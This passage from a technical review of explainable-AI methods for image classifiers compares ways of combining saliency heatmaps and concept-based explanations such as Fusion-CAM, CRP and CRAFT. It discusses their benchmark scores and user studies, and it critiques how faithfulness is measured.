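The constant prevents division by very small numbers. Values of 1, 10 and 100 times the average standard deviation were tried, and 10 was chosen. This makes the discount mild: a pixel with average disagreement loses only about 9% compared with a pixel on which all the methods agree.

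In the four-pixel example, the bottom left pixel still ranks first whatever the value of the constant. The two maps disagree about both the bottom left and the top left pixels, and we can't tell from the size of a disagreement which map is wrong. The rule favours pixels on which the methods agree, so it also keeps any errors they share.

### Results on five ImageNet networks

Rieger and Hansen averaged heatmaps from five methods and tested the result on five networks trained on ImageNet. They split each image into about 300 segments of similar colour and ranked the segments by their mean importance in the map. Then they replaced the segments with a uniform average colour, starting with the most important, and measured how quickly the class output fell, giving a higher score to a faster fall.

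| Map | Inception | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 76.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 81.4 | 72.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 73.7 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 77.9 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 83.9 | 75.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 86.1 | 73.5 |
| Mean of these five scores | 76.5 | 76.9 | 77.9 | 83.1 | 73.8 |
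| Average map | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.9 | 86.6 | 76.7 |
| Average map, discounted | 80.4 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 76.7 |

The average map scored about 3 to 4 points above the typical single method on every network. Its lead over the best single method was smaller and varied more, from 3.3 points on ResNet-101 to nothing on ResNet-50. On ResNet-101, the five methods scored within about two points of each other, so beating the typical method also meant beating the best. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation scored well above the others, and the average only matched it.

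These results are stronger than the identity guarantees, since it concerns squared error and doesn't imply that the average will match the best single method. The best single method changed from network to network, while the average was first or tied for first among the undiscounted maps on all five. A user who doesn't know which method suits a network might reasonably prefer the average. Discounting disagreement added at most half a point.

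The advantage of averaging shrank on simpler tasks. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, the averaged heatmap did about as well as guided backpropagation. Rieger and Hansen suggest that explanations of easier tasks involve less uncertainty, so averaging has less to remove.

Rieger and Hansen also compared maps with the areas that ten people had marked as important in 90 photographs. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, but it shows how much the choice of methods matters. On ResNet-101, the average of all five methods had a similarity of 0.63 to the human markings, the same as SmoothGrad alone. An average of only SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM reached 0.69. They picked these two because they had scored best on the same photographs, so 0.69 is probably somewhat inflated.

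Averages were also harder to manipulate than single maps when an attacker altered the image slightly to change its explanation.

### What the removal score rewards

The tie on ResNet-50 raises doubts about the score. Guided backpropagation ranked first among the single methods there, even though its maps hardly change when a network's upper layers are given random weights. A map can therefore score highly while containing little information about how the network chose its answer.

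*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) describes the score in more detail and uses it to compare methods on a network trained to recognise seven skin diseases. Of the two controls that ignore the network, a random ranking scored 19.2 and a simple edge detector scored 30.3. Saliency maps (25.7) and integrated gradients (29.2) scored below the edge detector, while Grad-CAM (35.2) and SmoothGrad (35.3) scored above it. Rieger and Hansen caution that they trained the network on a small dataset. On ImageNet, all the gradient-based methods beat the edge detector.

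The edge detector probably does well because a skin lesion has more edges than the smooth skin around it. Hiding the lesion lowers the output whether or not the map came from the network. In most ImageNet photographs, a map can likewise score well just by finding the main object.

Rieger and Hansen chose this score partly because it separates saliency maps from random rankings more clearly than older tests do. With forty images, the p-value for that comparison was 0.0000036, against 0.043 for a test that removes single pixels. But beating a random ranking is easy, and a better control would be a map that finds the object without using the network.

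The problem matters especially for averages. Averaging five maps that each contain a faint outline of the object will produce a clearer outline, since their noise partly cancels. This would raise the score even if none of the maps showed how the network distinguished a tiger cat from a Persian cat. Guided backpropagation also makes up a fifth of the average. One check would be to add the edge detector's picture to the average. If the score still rose, the gain couldn't come from better information about the network.

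### Choosing the weights for each image

Equal weights make sense only if the methods are about equally good. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, instead calculate new weights for every image, all non-negative and adding up to one. Since nobody knows the true map, they choose the weights that do best on a measurable test.

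Their main test of faithfulness, infidelity, replaces a random fifth of the image with a blurred copy and records how far the class score falls. The map's values in that area should add up to the size of that fall. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many such areas, so lower is better.

Let $r_i$ be the mismatch of map $i$ for one blurred area, meaning its predicted fall minus the actual fall. Because the weights $\omega_i$ add up to one, the mismatch of the combined map is the weighted sum of the single mismatches. Its infidelity is

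$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i \omega_i r_i\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_{i,j}\omega_i\,\omega_j\,\mathbb{E}[r_i r_j]$$

If the score falls by 2 and two maps predict falls of 3 and 1, their equally weighted average matches the fall exactly. If both maps predict 3, every weighted average is also 3, so no choice of weights reduces the error. The expression is a quadratic function of the weights, and standard software finds its minimum quickly. Decker and colleagues estimate the expression from 50 blurred areas per image.

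When the same calculation is applied to the four-pixel network, with the removal effects as the target, the best weight for the saliency map is zero. Any positive weight makes the combination worse than Grad-CAM alone, so optimising the weights can amount to choosing a single method.

Decker and colleagues prove two results. One is a weighted version of Rieger and Hansen's identity, with the chosen measure in place of distance from an unknown truth. The combined map scores at least as well as the weighted average of the single maps, and the gain is larger when the maps respond differently to the test. The other result limits the cost of estimating the weights from a sample. With $k$ methods and $m$ test areas, the following holds with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$:

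$$Q(\hat\omega) - \min_\omega Q(\omega) \le C\sqrt{\frac{4\ln(16k/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $Q$ is the measure to be minimised, $\hat\omega$ are the estimated weights and $C$ is a constant. Using four times as many test areas halves the bound. The permitted weights include putting all the weight on one map, so the best combination is never worse than the best single map on the chosen measure. The estimated combination can be worse than the best combination by at most the bound. But $C$ grows with the size of the blurred areas, so for images the bound may be too loose to be informative with 50 samples.

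The experiments are therefore more useful than the guarantee. Decker and colleagues combined seven methods and evaluated the result on 200 new blurred areas per image. For the three convolutional networks, infidelity was:

| Map | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 2.604 | 2.916 | 0.494 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.646 | 2.922 | 0.478 |
| Plain average of seven methods | 2.661 | 2.928 | 0.479 |
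| Weights chosen for low infidelity | 2.390 | 2.595 | 0.443 |

The optimised weights lowered infidelity by 7 to 11% compared with the best single map. The plain average was slightly worse than the best single map on all three networks and both transformers. This differs from Rieger and Hansen's results, but both results are consistent with the identity. The seven methods included gradient times input and Eigen-CAM, which did much worse than the others on some networks and made the average worse.

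The new blurred areas show that the weights didn't merely fit the first 50. But they still test the same property that the weights were chosen to improve. Decker and colleagues therefore also used a different removal test, ROAD, which fills in the removed pixels from their neighbours. They applied it to ResNet-18 with another set of seven methods and averaged the fall in the network's output over nine levels of removal. A larger fall is better:

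| Map | Average fall |
|---|---|
| Weights chosen for low infidelity | 9.50 |
| Plain average | 9.57 |
| Guided backpropagation | 9.77 |
| VarGrad | 9.84 |
| Weights chosen for infidelity and stability | 10.25 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 10.37 |

The weights chosen for faithfulness did worse than the plain average and two single methods on this second test of faithfulness. The weights chosen for stability did best, meaning weights chosen so that the map changes little when the image changes slightly. Stability has no direct connection with faithfulness, since a map that never changed would be perfectly stable. Guided backpropagation was the most stable single method on this network, so it may have received much of the weight in this combination. It is unclear whether the combination explained the network better or mainly located the object better.

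Decker and colleagues found that the weight of each method varied widely from image to image, often from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The preferred methods also differed between networks. This is evidence against any fixed recipe for combining maps. Using more methods did not always help either. On ResNet-18, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three, but only to 2.43 with seven.

The same procedure can combine different settings of one method. Decker and colleagues used it to combine six versions of LIME. For small objects, it gave more weight to the versions that highlight few regions. This is a sensible use, because all six versions are meant to measure the same thing.

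The researchers took absolute values before combining the maps, so the combined map can't show that the dog's head counts against "tiger cat". They also acknowledge that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over into the combined map.

### Fusion-CAM

Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion-CAM*, published in March 2026, merge Grad-CAM with the gradient-free Score-CAM. They argue that Grad-CAM often marks only the most distinctive part of an object, while Score-CAM covers more of it but blurs the details. Fusion-CAM works in three steps:

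1. Set the lowest 10% of the Grad-CAM values to zero.
2. Multiply the image by each map, record how much more confident the network is than for a black image, and use these differences as weights to add the maps.
3. Weight the combined map and the Score-CAM map in the same way and merge them pixel by pixel.

If the two values at a pixel are $a$ and $b$, their similarity is $s = 1 - |a - b|$ and the merged value is

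$$s\,\max(a,b) + (1-s)\,\frac{a+b}{2}$$

For values of 0.8 and 0.6, the result is 0.78, close to the larger value. For 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.58, still above the average of 0.5. For values between 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to the larger value minus $(a-b)^2/2$, so the result is never below the plain average, and the rule tends to highlight a region even where the maps disagree.

This matters because the main test is Average Drop, the loss of confidence after multiplying the image by the heatmap. A map that highlights everything gets a perfect score. These are the results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, along with a second test that reveals pixels in order of importance (insertion) and removes them in the same order (deletion):

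| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.32 | 61.19 | 18.23 | 42.96 |
| Score-CAM | 20.13 | 64.90 | 21.13 | 43.77 |
| Group-CAM | 19.29 | 65.48 | 17.86 | 47.62 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.25 | 67.12 | 19.26 | 47.86 |

Group-CAM is a faster method related to Score-CAM that masks the image with groups of similar feature maps. Fusion-CAM beat it by six points on Average Drop but by only 0.24 on the combined score, insertion minus deletion. Fusion-CAM did worse than both Group-CAM and Grad-CAM on deletion alone. Its lead on the combined score was larger on some other datasets, such as PlantVillage's pictures of diseased leaves, where it scored 52.47 and the best single method, Score-CAM, scored 47.27.

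Dekdegue and colleagues compared ten thresholds for the first step using Average Drop and a related measure on the same datasets, and chose 10%. The threshold had little effect, since Average Drop on ImageNet was 13.73 without one. The larger problem is that Fusion-CAM sets its weights by masking the image and measuring the network's confidence, which is nearly the same operation that Average Drop uses. Its large lead on Average Drop is therefore partly a result of how it sets its weights. Insertion and deletion are fairer tests because the weights don't depend on them directly.

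Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps without weights brought Average Drop to 17.96, better than either map alone. Weighting the sum lowered it to 15.26, and the full method lowered it to 13.25. Replacing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ made the merged map worse on ImageNet, at 14.77, even though Grad-CAM++ alone scored better than Grad-CAM. As in the identity, a map's contribution depends on both its own quality and how it differs from the others.

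Using ResNet-50 makes the results harder to interpret as improvements in faithfulness. In a standard ResNet-50, each positive cell of the final Grad-CAM map is proportional to that position's contribution to the class score. Mixing in Score-CAM moves the map away from these contributions. The merged map may still describe the pixels better, since each cell depends on a larger area than it covers on screen, but a lower Average Drop doesn't establish this.

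### Ensemble-CAM

Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, use a simpler rule, averaging the maps from Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++ and keeping only the highest 10% of the values. The network, a DenseNet-161, classifies faces as real or fake (such as printed photographs and masks) and was correct on 93.33% of the test images.

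To test the maps, Shadman and colleagues covered all but the most important tenth of each image and measured how much the network's confidence fell. They did this for all 4,000 test images, half of them real faces. As a control, they repeated the test with random areas of the same size left uncovered.

| Area kept | Average loss of confidence | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 37.08% | 50.58% |
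| Grad-CAM | 28.75% | 35.33% |
| Random | 26.42% | 26.90% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21.21% | 27.05% |
| Ensemble-CAM | 15.43% | 15.90% |

The merged map beat the best single map by almost six percentage points, and there is no sign that the researchers tuned the merging rule on this test. But leaving random areas visible preserved more confidence than leaving those chosen by Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, and changed slightly fewer predictions than Grad-CAM++. Either two of the three maps were worse than random at finding important areas, or the test measures something other than importance. With nine tenths of the face covered, the network may react mainly to the shape and position of what remains. Averaging three maps could leave a different pattern of visible patches, which might account for some of the gain.

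The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is also puzzling, because the two methods should give the same map at the last feature maps before a DenseNet's pooling step. The researchers presumably took the maps from earlier in the network. They don't compare layers, so it's unclear whether a better choice of layer could have helped as much as merging.

### Choosing the maps after seeing the score

*MetaCAM* (Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues, 2023) goes further in fitting the combination to the metric used to evaluate it. The method sums as many as eleven maps and keeps only the pixels with the highest totals. For each image, it tries different percentages of pixels to keep and selects the one with the best ROAD score. The researchers also used ROAD to find the best set of maps and to compare the result with single methods.

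Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the gain with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The eleven single maps for "cat" scored between −0.101 and 0.172 on a DenseNet-161, and the best combination reached 0.393. Part of the improvement came from discarding weaker pixels, which also helped the single maps. They tested the single maps with various percentages of pixels discarded too, and the combination still scored higher.

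An earlier combination had scored 0.295. Adding a map of random noise raised this to 0.314, while instead adding Eigen-CAM, which had highlighted the dog, raised it to 0.393. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that bad maps force the method to keep only the pixels on which the others agree most strongly. That is possible, since the best percentage of pixels also fell, from 19 to 15 with noise and to 10 with Eigen-CAM. A simpler explanation is that trying many combinations on one image and keeping the best will find improvements by chance.

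Random noise contains no information about the network, so the merged map can't have gained any when its score rose from 0.295 to 0.314. This test is close to the control suggested above for the edge detector, and it shows that a small rise in a removal score is weak evidence for a better explanation. Kaczmarek and colleagues warn that an equally weighted average can do worse than the best single map when some of the maps in it are wrong.

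### Disagreements that merging hides

In *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025) combined Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT heatmaps for a network that distinguishes two regional song types of Bewick's wren. The network takes a spectrogram of each song, a picture of pitch against time, as input, and its accuracy was 94.8%. They tried averaging the two maps and taking the larger value at each pixel.

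They judged the merged maps by eye and by the share of pixels above various levels of importance. Taking the larger value at each pixel gave the highest share, which they present as a sign that this method captured more relevant features. But taking the larger value always gives at least as many bright pixels as either original, even if one of them is noise. The study includes no test of faithfulness.

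In the separate maps for the Mexican song type, Grad-CAM often highlighted the echo after the song had ended, while DeepLIFT marked only the song. The network might be using the echo, which could depend on where the bird was recorded, or Grad-CAM might be too coarse to separate the echo from the final notes. The merged map hides this disagreement because the echo becomes part of one large bright area. Removing the echo from the recordings and running the network again would show whether it affects the network's answer.

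## Joining pictures of features to maps of influence

A merged heatmap still shows only locations in an image, and feature visualisation shows patterns without showing whether they affected a given decision. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah et al., 2018) combines the two in interfaces built around GoogLeNet. Its main example is a photograph of a Labrador retriever.

### The Labrador, step by step

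For one position in the photograph, the researchers replaced each channel's activation with its feature visualisation and sorted the pictures by how strongly the channels fired. They call the result a semantic dictionary. Many pictures resemble familiar things, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur. The researchers used pictures instead of words because words lose detail. For example, GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy or long the ear is and in what surrounds it.

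Repeating this at every position gives a grid of small pictures laid out like the photograph, in which a larger picture means stronger activation. Grids for successive layers show edges first, then shapes and parts of objects. But the grid only shows what the network detected, so the next step is to estimate how much each detection mattered. For position $p$, channel $k$ and class $c$, the researchers multiplied the activation by its gradient:

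$$E_{p,k} = A_{p,k}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{p,k}}$$

A made-up layer with three channels and two positions shows what this adds. For simplicity, each channel has the same gradient at both positions.

| Channel | Activation at ear | Activation on body | Gradient for "Labrador" | Effect at ear | Effect on body | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 5 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
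| Fur | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Pointed ear | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| All channels | | | | 9 | 4 | 13 |

The fur channel fired most strongly, but the floppy-ear channel contributed more to the "Labrador" score. A heatmap would show only the 9 and the 4 in the bottom row, so a reader would learn that the region around the ear mattered. The 10 in the top row supports the more specific claim that a floppy-ear detector fired at the ear and raised the "Labrador" score. A pointed-ear detector also responded weakly and lowered the score, but the heatmap would include this effect in the 9 without showing it separately.

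The interface shows a picture for each of the channels with the largest total effects. Pointing at a picture overlays that channel's feature map on the photograph and shows the classes the channel supports most. Users can also compare two classes, or trace which channels in a lower layer contributed most to the floppy-ear detector. One weakness is that the feature map shows where the channel fired, which isn't always where it influenced the decision, as in the example against Grad-CAM's averaging.

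### Grouping channels

A layer has tens of thousands of separate activations, far too many to read. The researchers therefore looked for channels that fire together, using non-negative matrix factorisation. This approximates the layer's activations with a small number of groups:

$$A_{p,k} \approx \sum_g u_{p,g}\,v_{g,k}, \qquad u, v \ge 0$$

The numbers $v_{g,k}$ show which channels belong to group $g$, and they can be turned into a picture. The numbers $u_{p,g}$ form a heatmap of how strongly the group is present at each position. Summing activation times gradient over the group gives the group's effect on the class.

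Grouping makes the display readable, but the result depends on which groups are chosen. The activations in the table split exactly into two groups in more than one way. One split puts everything at the ear in a "head" group and the fur on the body in a "body" group, with effects of 9 and 4. Another puts both ear channels in an "ears" group and the fur from both places in a "fur" group, with effects of 7 and 6. Both pairs add up to 13, but a reader would conclude from the first that the head mattered more than twice as much as the body, and from the second that ears and fur mattered about equally. Both splits also hide the pointed-ear channel's negative effect within a group's total.

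The researchers can also choose whether the groups should most accurately reproduce the activations, the gradients or the effects. Their published example uses the activations, so its groups summarise what the network detected and could leave out a channel with a weak activation but a large effect.

### The researchers' own doubts

Olah and his co-authors call their interfaces speculative and question both the pictures of features and the maps of influence. A channel's picture is useful only if the channel responds to much the same thing in different images and the picture shows what that is. They thought this held for many GoogLeNet channels, but others respond to mixtures, such as cats and cars. They chose GoogLeNet because its channels seem unusually meaningful, so the same displays may be harder to read for other networks.

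They suspected that no existing attribution method was quite right, partly because it is hard to divide credit between features that matter only together. They considered attribution between neighbouring layers safe because the connection is almost linear. Between distant layers, they found that high-level channels gave more consistent results than pixels did, but they reported this from experience, without measurements.

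Some of the maps also don't use the network's exact gradients. For the maps of positions, the researchers spread the gradient across each pooled neighbourhood and cancelled the checkerboard noise described earlier. The article includes no test of whether the displays help people understand the network.

### Concept relevance propagation

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, trace a channel's influence all the way down to the pixels instead of showing everywhere it fired. Their method, CRP, builds on the division of the class score in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Let $z_{ij}$ be what unit $i$ sends to unit $j$ (its activation times the connecting weight), and let $z_j$ be the sum of everything unit $j$ receives. Unit $i$ then gets this share of unit $j$'s relevance $R_j$:

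$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Suppose a dog-head unit has a relevance of 6 and receives 3 from a floppy-ear channel and 1 from a fur channel. The ear channel gets 4.5 and the fur channel 1.5. CRP uses this rule as follows:

1. Pass relevance down from the class score to a chosen layer, and add it up over all positions for each channel.
2. Select the channels with the most relevance.
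3. For one of these channels, set the relevance of all the others in the layer to zero and continue down to the pixels. The result is a heatmap of that channel's part in the decision.
4. Search a photo collection for images in which the same channel had the most relevance, and show only the parts it used.

For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head. CRP located channels for a red spot and black eyes there, but the channel that contributed most responded to the dotted pattern on the body. The researchers chose names such as "red spot" themselves after looking at the example images.

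The fourth step shows what the network uses a channel for, whereas ordinary dataset examples show what makes the channel fire. In a VGG-16 network, several channels responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detected white strokes in general, but the images in which they had the most relevance showed that the network mainly used them to detect written characters. The same search found watermarks in other ImageNet classes, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". One of the channels also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it could harm the network's performance. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 most relevant watermark channels one after another, the network became less confident but could still recognise the safe from other features.

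Their comparison of laptops and remote controls is the clearest case for measuring influence as well as activation. Four channels responded to buttons and had partly similar feature maps. For "remote control", the two channels for round buttons supported the class and the one for keyboard keys counted against it. For "laptop", these effects were nearly reversed. Neither the feature maps nor pictures of buttons would have shown this difference.

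However, CRP inherits LRP's weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues' explanation of why guided backpropagation reproduces the input image also applies to a common form of LRP, so the fine detail in a channel's heatmap may come partly from the input image.

### CRAFT

The groups in the Labrador display apply to a single photograph. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for groups that recur across a whole class:

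1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes, and cut random crops from them.
2. Run the crops through the network, average each channel over all positions, and factorise the resulting table of crops and channels. Each group of channels is a "concept", illustrated by the crops in which it is strongest.
3. Measure each concept's importance by weakening the concepts at random and running the rest of the network.
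4. If a concept seems to mix several things, take the tenth of the crops in which it is strongest and factorise their activations in an earlier layer.
5. For a new photograph, calculate how much of each concept it contains, and use a method such as Grad-CAM to show where.

The third step multiplies each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1 and records the score $Y$. The concept's importance is its total Sobol index:

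$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\text{others}})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is how much the score varies, on average, when only concept $i$ changes. For a score of $3M_1 + M_2$, the indices of the two concepts are 0.9 and 0.1. For a score of $M_1 M_2$, where neither concept has any effect without the other, each index is about 0.57, and the total exceeds one because both indices include the interaction. A score of $3M_1 - M_2$ also gives 0.9 and 0.1, although the second concept lowers the score. The index therefore shows that a concept matters, but not whether it supports the class.

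In one example, a ResNet50 labelled an image of an astronaut on the moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts CRAFT identified were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow. This explanation is more informative than a heatmap over the astronaut's legs, and one could test it by editing the ground or the suit.

To check that the concepts were coherent, Fel and colleagues asked 73 people to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which showed the same concept. Machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and lay participants 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. With the finer concepts from the fourth step, accuracy rose to 75% and 67%, though only the lay participants' improvement was statistically significant. So people can recognise a common theme in the crops, but this doesn't show that they name it correctly.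 Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and may invite confirmation bias. They also warn that the factorisation may not be unique, although their results varied little from run to run.

### Words for class activation maps

Two methods from 2025 try to supply the names automatically. Both use vision-language models such as CLIP, which has learned to match images with text and represents both as lists of numbers.

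Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TextCAM*, first collect the training images that activate each channel most and least. They find the direction in CLIP's numbers, $p_k$, that best separates the two sets, and use it as a description of channel $k$. To explain a prediction, they weight each direction by the channel's average activation $a_k$ and its class activation map weight $\alpha_k^c$:

$$T_c = \sum_k \alpha_k^c\,a_k\,p_k$$

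The method then searches a vocabulary for a few dissimilar words whose CLIP representations together come close to $T_c$. It can also divide the channels among these words and draw a separate heatmap for each word. For an American egret, the heatmaps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" highlighted different regions.

Their best test addresses cues without a location. Two classifiers shared convolutional layers, but one distinguished cubes from balls and the other red objects from blue ones. In two demonstration images, the classifiers' Grad-CAM maps were nearly identical because both covered the object. TextCAM gave the relevant shape for one classifier and the relevant colour for the other, and was right on all 100 test images for each. However, the images were simple computer-generated scenes and the vocabulary had only six words.

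Zhao and colleagues also reduced a shape classifier's reliance on colour by switching off 175 of its 2,048 features, which raised its accuracy on colour-balanced images from 75.7% to 84.3%. They found these features with a separate colour classifier, so the improvement isn't evidence that TextCAM's words can locate a shortcut. They say their explanations improve human understanding, but they report no user study.

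In *CE-FAM*, Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) train a small additional network to imitate CLIP's representation of an image, using the classifier's activations as input. Comparing the network's output with CLIP's representation of a word such as "yellow" gives a score for that concept. Applying Grad-CAM to this score instead of the class score shows where the concept is in the image. To estimate the concept's contribution, they take up to 20 of the channels most important to it, replace them one at a time with an average value, and measure how far the class probability falls.

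The locations are often wrong. Kuroki and Yamasaki compared them with human-drawn outlines and counted a hit when a region's accuracy was more than halfway between that of a random region and that of an ideal one. On ResNet50, CE-FAM's hit rate was 24.7%, compared with 19.9% for CLIP-Dissect, which links concepts to single channels. These figures use whichever of four candidate regions fitted the outline best. With only the first choice, CE-FAM's rate was 14.9%. For colours, even with four candidates, CE-FAM's rate was 11.4%, compared with 27.0% for CLIP-Dissect.

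There is no known correct answer for the contributions, so Kuroki and Yamasaki checked them only on examples. In one, ResNet50 had classified a photograph of an indigo bunting as a goldfinch. The method gave "yellow" a strong negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when the researchers masked the yellow areas, the network classified the bird correctly. This is good evidence about that photograph, but in general CLIP may miss fine details, and two concepts that share channels can both get credit for the same effect.

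### Tests of whether people can predict the network

If an explanation reveals a rule that the network follows, people who have seen it should be able to predict the network's answers on new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, one kind of heatmap. They then predicted the network's answers on seven new images without explanations.

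In the first of three tasks, a GoogLeNet trained to distinguish huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a network distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which non-experts find very hard. In the third, a ResNet50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to work out when it would fail. Half of the predictions shown in the husky and fox tasks were wrong, so participants could not rely on recognising the animals alone.

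The table gives each group's accuracy divided by that of participants who saw no explanations, so a value above 1 means the explanations helped. The last three rows come from the CRAFT study, which used the same procedure. ACE is an older method that cuts images into segments and groups those with similar activations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
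| Map made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and locations | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

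Heatmaps helped in the first two tasks. Grad-CAM was most useful for finding the background shortcut, and saliency and SmoothGrad were most useful in the leaf task. In the fox task, no heatmap improved people's predictions. Colin and colleagues argue that heatmaps show where to look but not what the network uses there. Both kinds of fox have ears, so highlighting an ear helps little if the difference is in its shape. They found some support for this, as heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only three tasks and they also differed in other ways.

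They also found that methods with better scores on a deletion test were no more useful to people, and possibly less useful. This could mean that faithful maps can be hard to use or, given the problems with deletion tests described earlier, that the test doesn't measure faithfulness well.

The husky task gives the most direct evidence that combining helps. Grad-CAM, which shows only locations, scored 1.34, and CRAFT's concepts without locations scored 1.38. Concepts and locations together scored 1.53, and in the last round participants who saw both predicted the network's decision correctly 95.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for Grad-CAM and 62.9% without explanations. But on the leaves task, the combination scored only 0.02 more than the best heatmap.

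CRAFT scored below 1 on the foxes. This weakens Colin's diagnosis that people lacked information about what the network was detecting, because CRAFT gave them that information and they still couldn't predict the network's decisions. Perhaps CRAFT's concepts were too coarse to separate two such similar animals, or perhaps no simple rule describes the network's mistakes.

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with 465 participants, replacing the leaves with otters and beavers. Their method finds a small set of internal features that is enough to reproduce the prediction and shows the image regions that activate them. Participants made significantly better predictions with it than with ACE or CRAFT in the husky and otter tasks. Again, no method beat having no explanation on the foxes. ACE scored 1.15 on huskies in the CRAFT study but 1.01 here, so small differences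 between scores from separate studies mean little.

CRP did well in a different kind of test. Achtibat and colleagues trained one VGG-16 to rely on a thick black border around the image and another not to. They asked groups of 25 online participants whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, people were right 89.1% of the time when it had and 72.6% when it hadn't. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% for Grad-CAM, and 53.7% and 49.7% for integrated gradients, which is close to guessing. CRP was also significantly better than plain LRP, which uses the same backward pass without separate channels or example images, so the improvement probably comes from those additions. But the participants knew which cue to look for, and Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 experiments suggest that finding an unknown shortcut is much harder.

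### Do the errors add up?

A joined explanation can be wrong in more ways than a heatmap. For example, the estimated effect of a channel that responds to both cats and cars may be accurate, but the explanation is false if the channel's picture shows a cat when a car made it fire. Suppose, for illustration, that a channel's picture correctly shows what made it fire in 80% of cases, and that the direction of its estimated effect is also right in 80%. If the errors are independent, both are right only 64% of the time, and an explanation with five such channels is entirely correct about 11% of the time.

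Joining feature pictures to heatmaps can also make errors easier to notice. If the channel thought to detect floppy ears activates over the grass, its picture or its name must be incomplete. A heatmap alone doesn't allow this check. However, the check only catches errors that show up as an odd location, and it can't reveal that a channel that activated on the ear had no effect on the decision.

A detailed explanation may also convince people whether or not it is true. The fox results are consistent with this. In the last round, participants who saw ACE's concepts predicted the network correctly 46.1% of the time, compared with 58.8% for those who saw no explanation. The concepts may have led the first group to a wrong rule, or just confused them.

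In Achtibat and colleagues' study, however, the more detailed explanation was not the most persuasive. Participants who saw integrated gradients did worst but were the most confident, at about 77%. Those who saw CRP did best, reported about 76% confidence, and rated their explanations the least clear. People evidently can't judge an explanation's accuracy by how clear it seems, but this problem affects simple heatmaps too. A fairer test of the worry would compare a true joined explanation with an equally detailed false one.

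Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, used a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Its explanations were hand-picked image snippets that matched the scene more or less closely. The 33 participants noticed when the snippets showed a person in the wrong position relative to the tracks. For less important details, such as what the person was doing, they rated varied snippets no higher than consistently wrong ones, although variety could mean that the AI had correctly learned to ignore those details. People seem to judge the snippets by how closely they match the picture, which is a test of plausibility. Because no real network produced the snippets, the study can't show whether people would recognise an unfaithful explanation.

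One remedy is to test each link between a feature and a region before showing it. Geng and colleagues use Grad-CAM, and other heatmap methods if it fails, only to suggest which region activates a feature. They then blur that region and accept it only if the feature switches off. If no region passes, they give the feature no location. The blur could disturb the network, as in any occlusion test, and people still have to name the pattern by looking at the accepted regions. But heatmap errors are less likely to reach the user, because the blur test can reject a wrong region.
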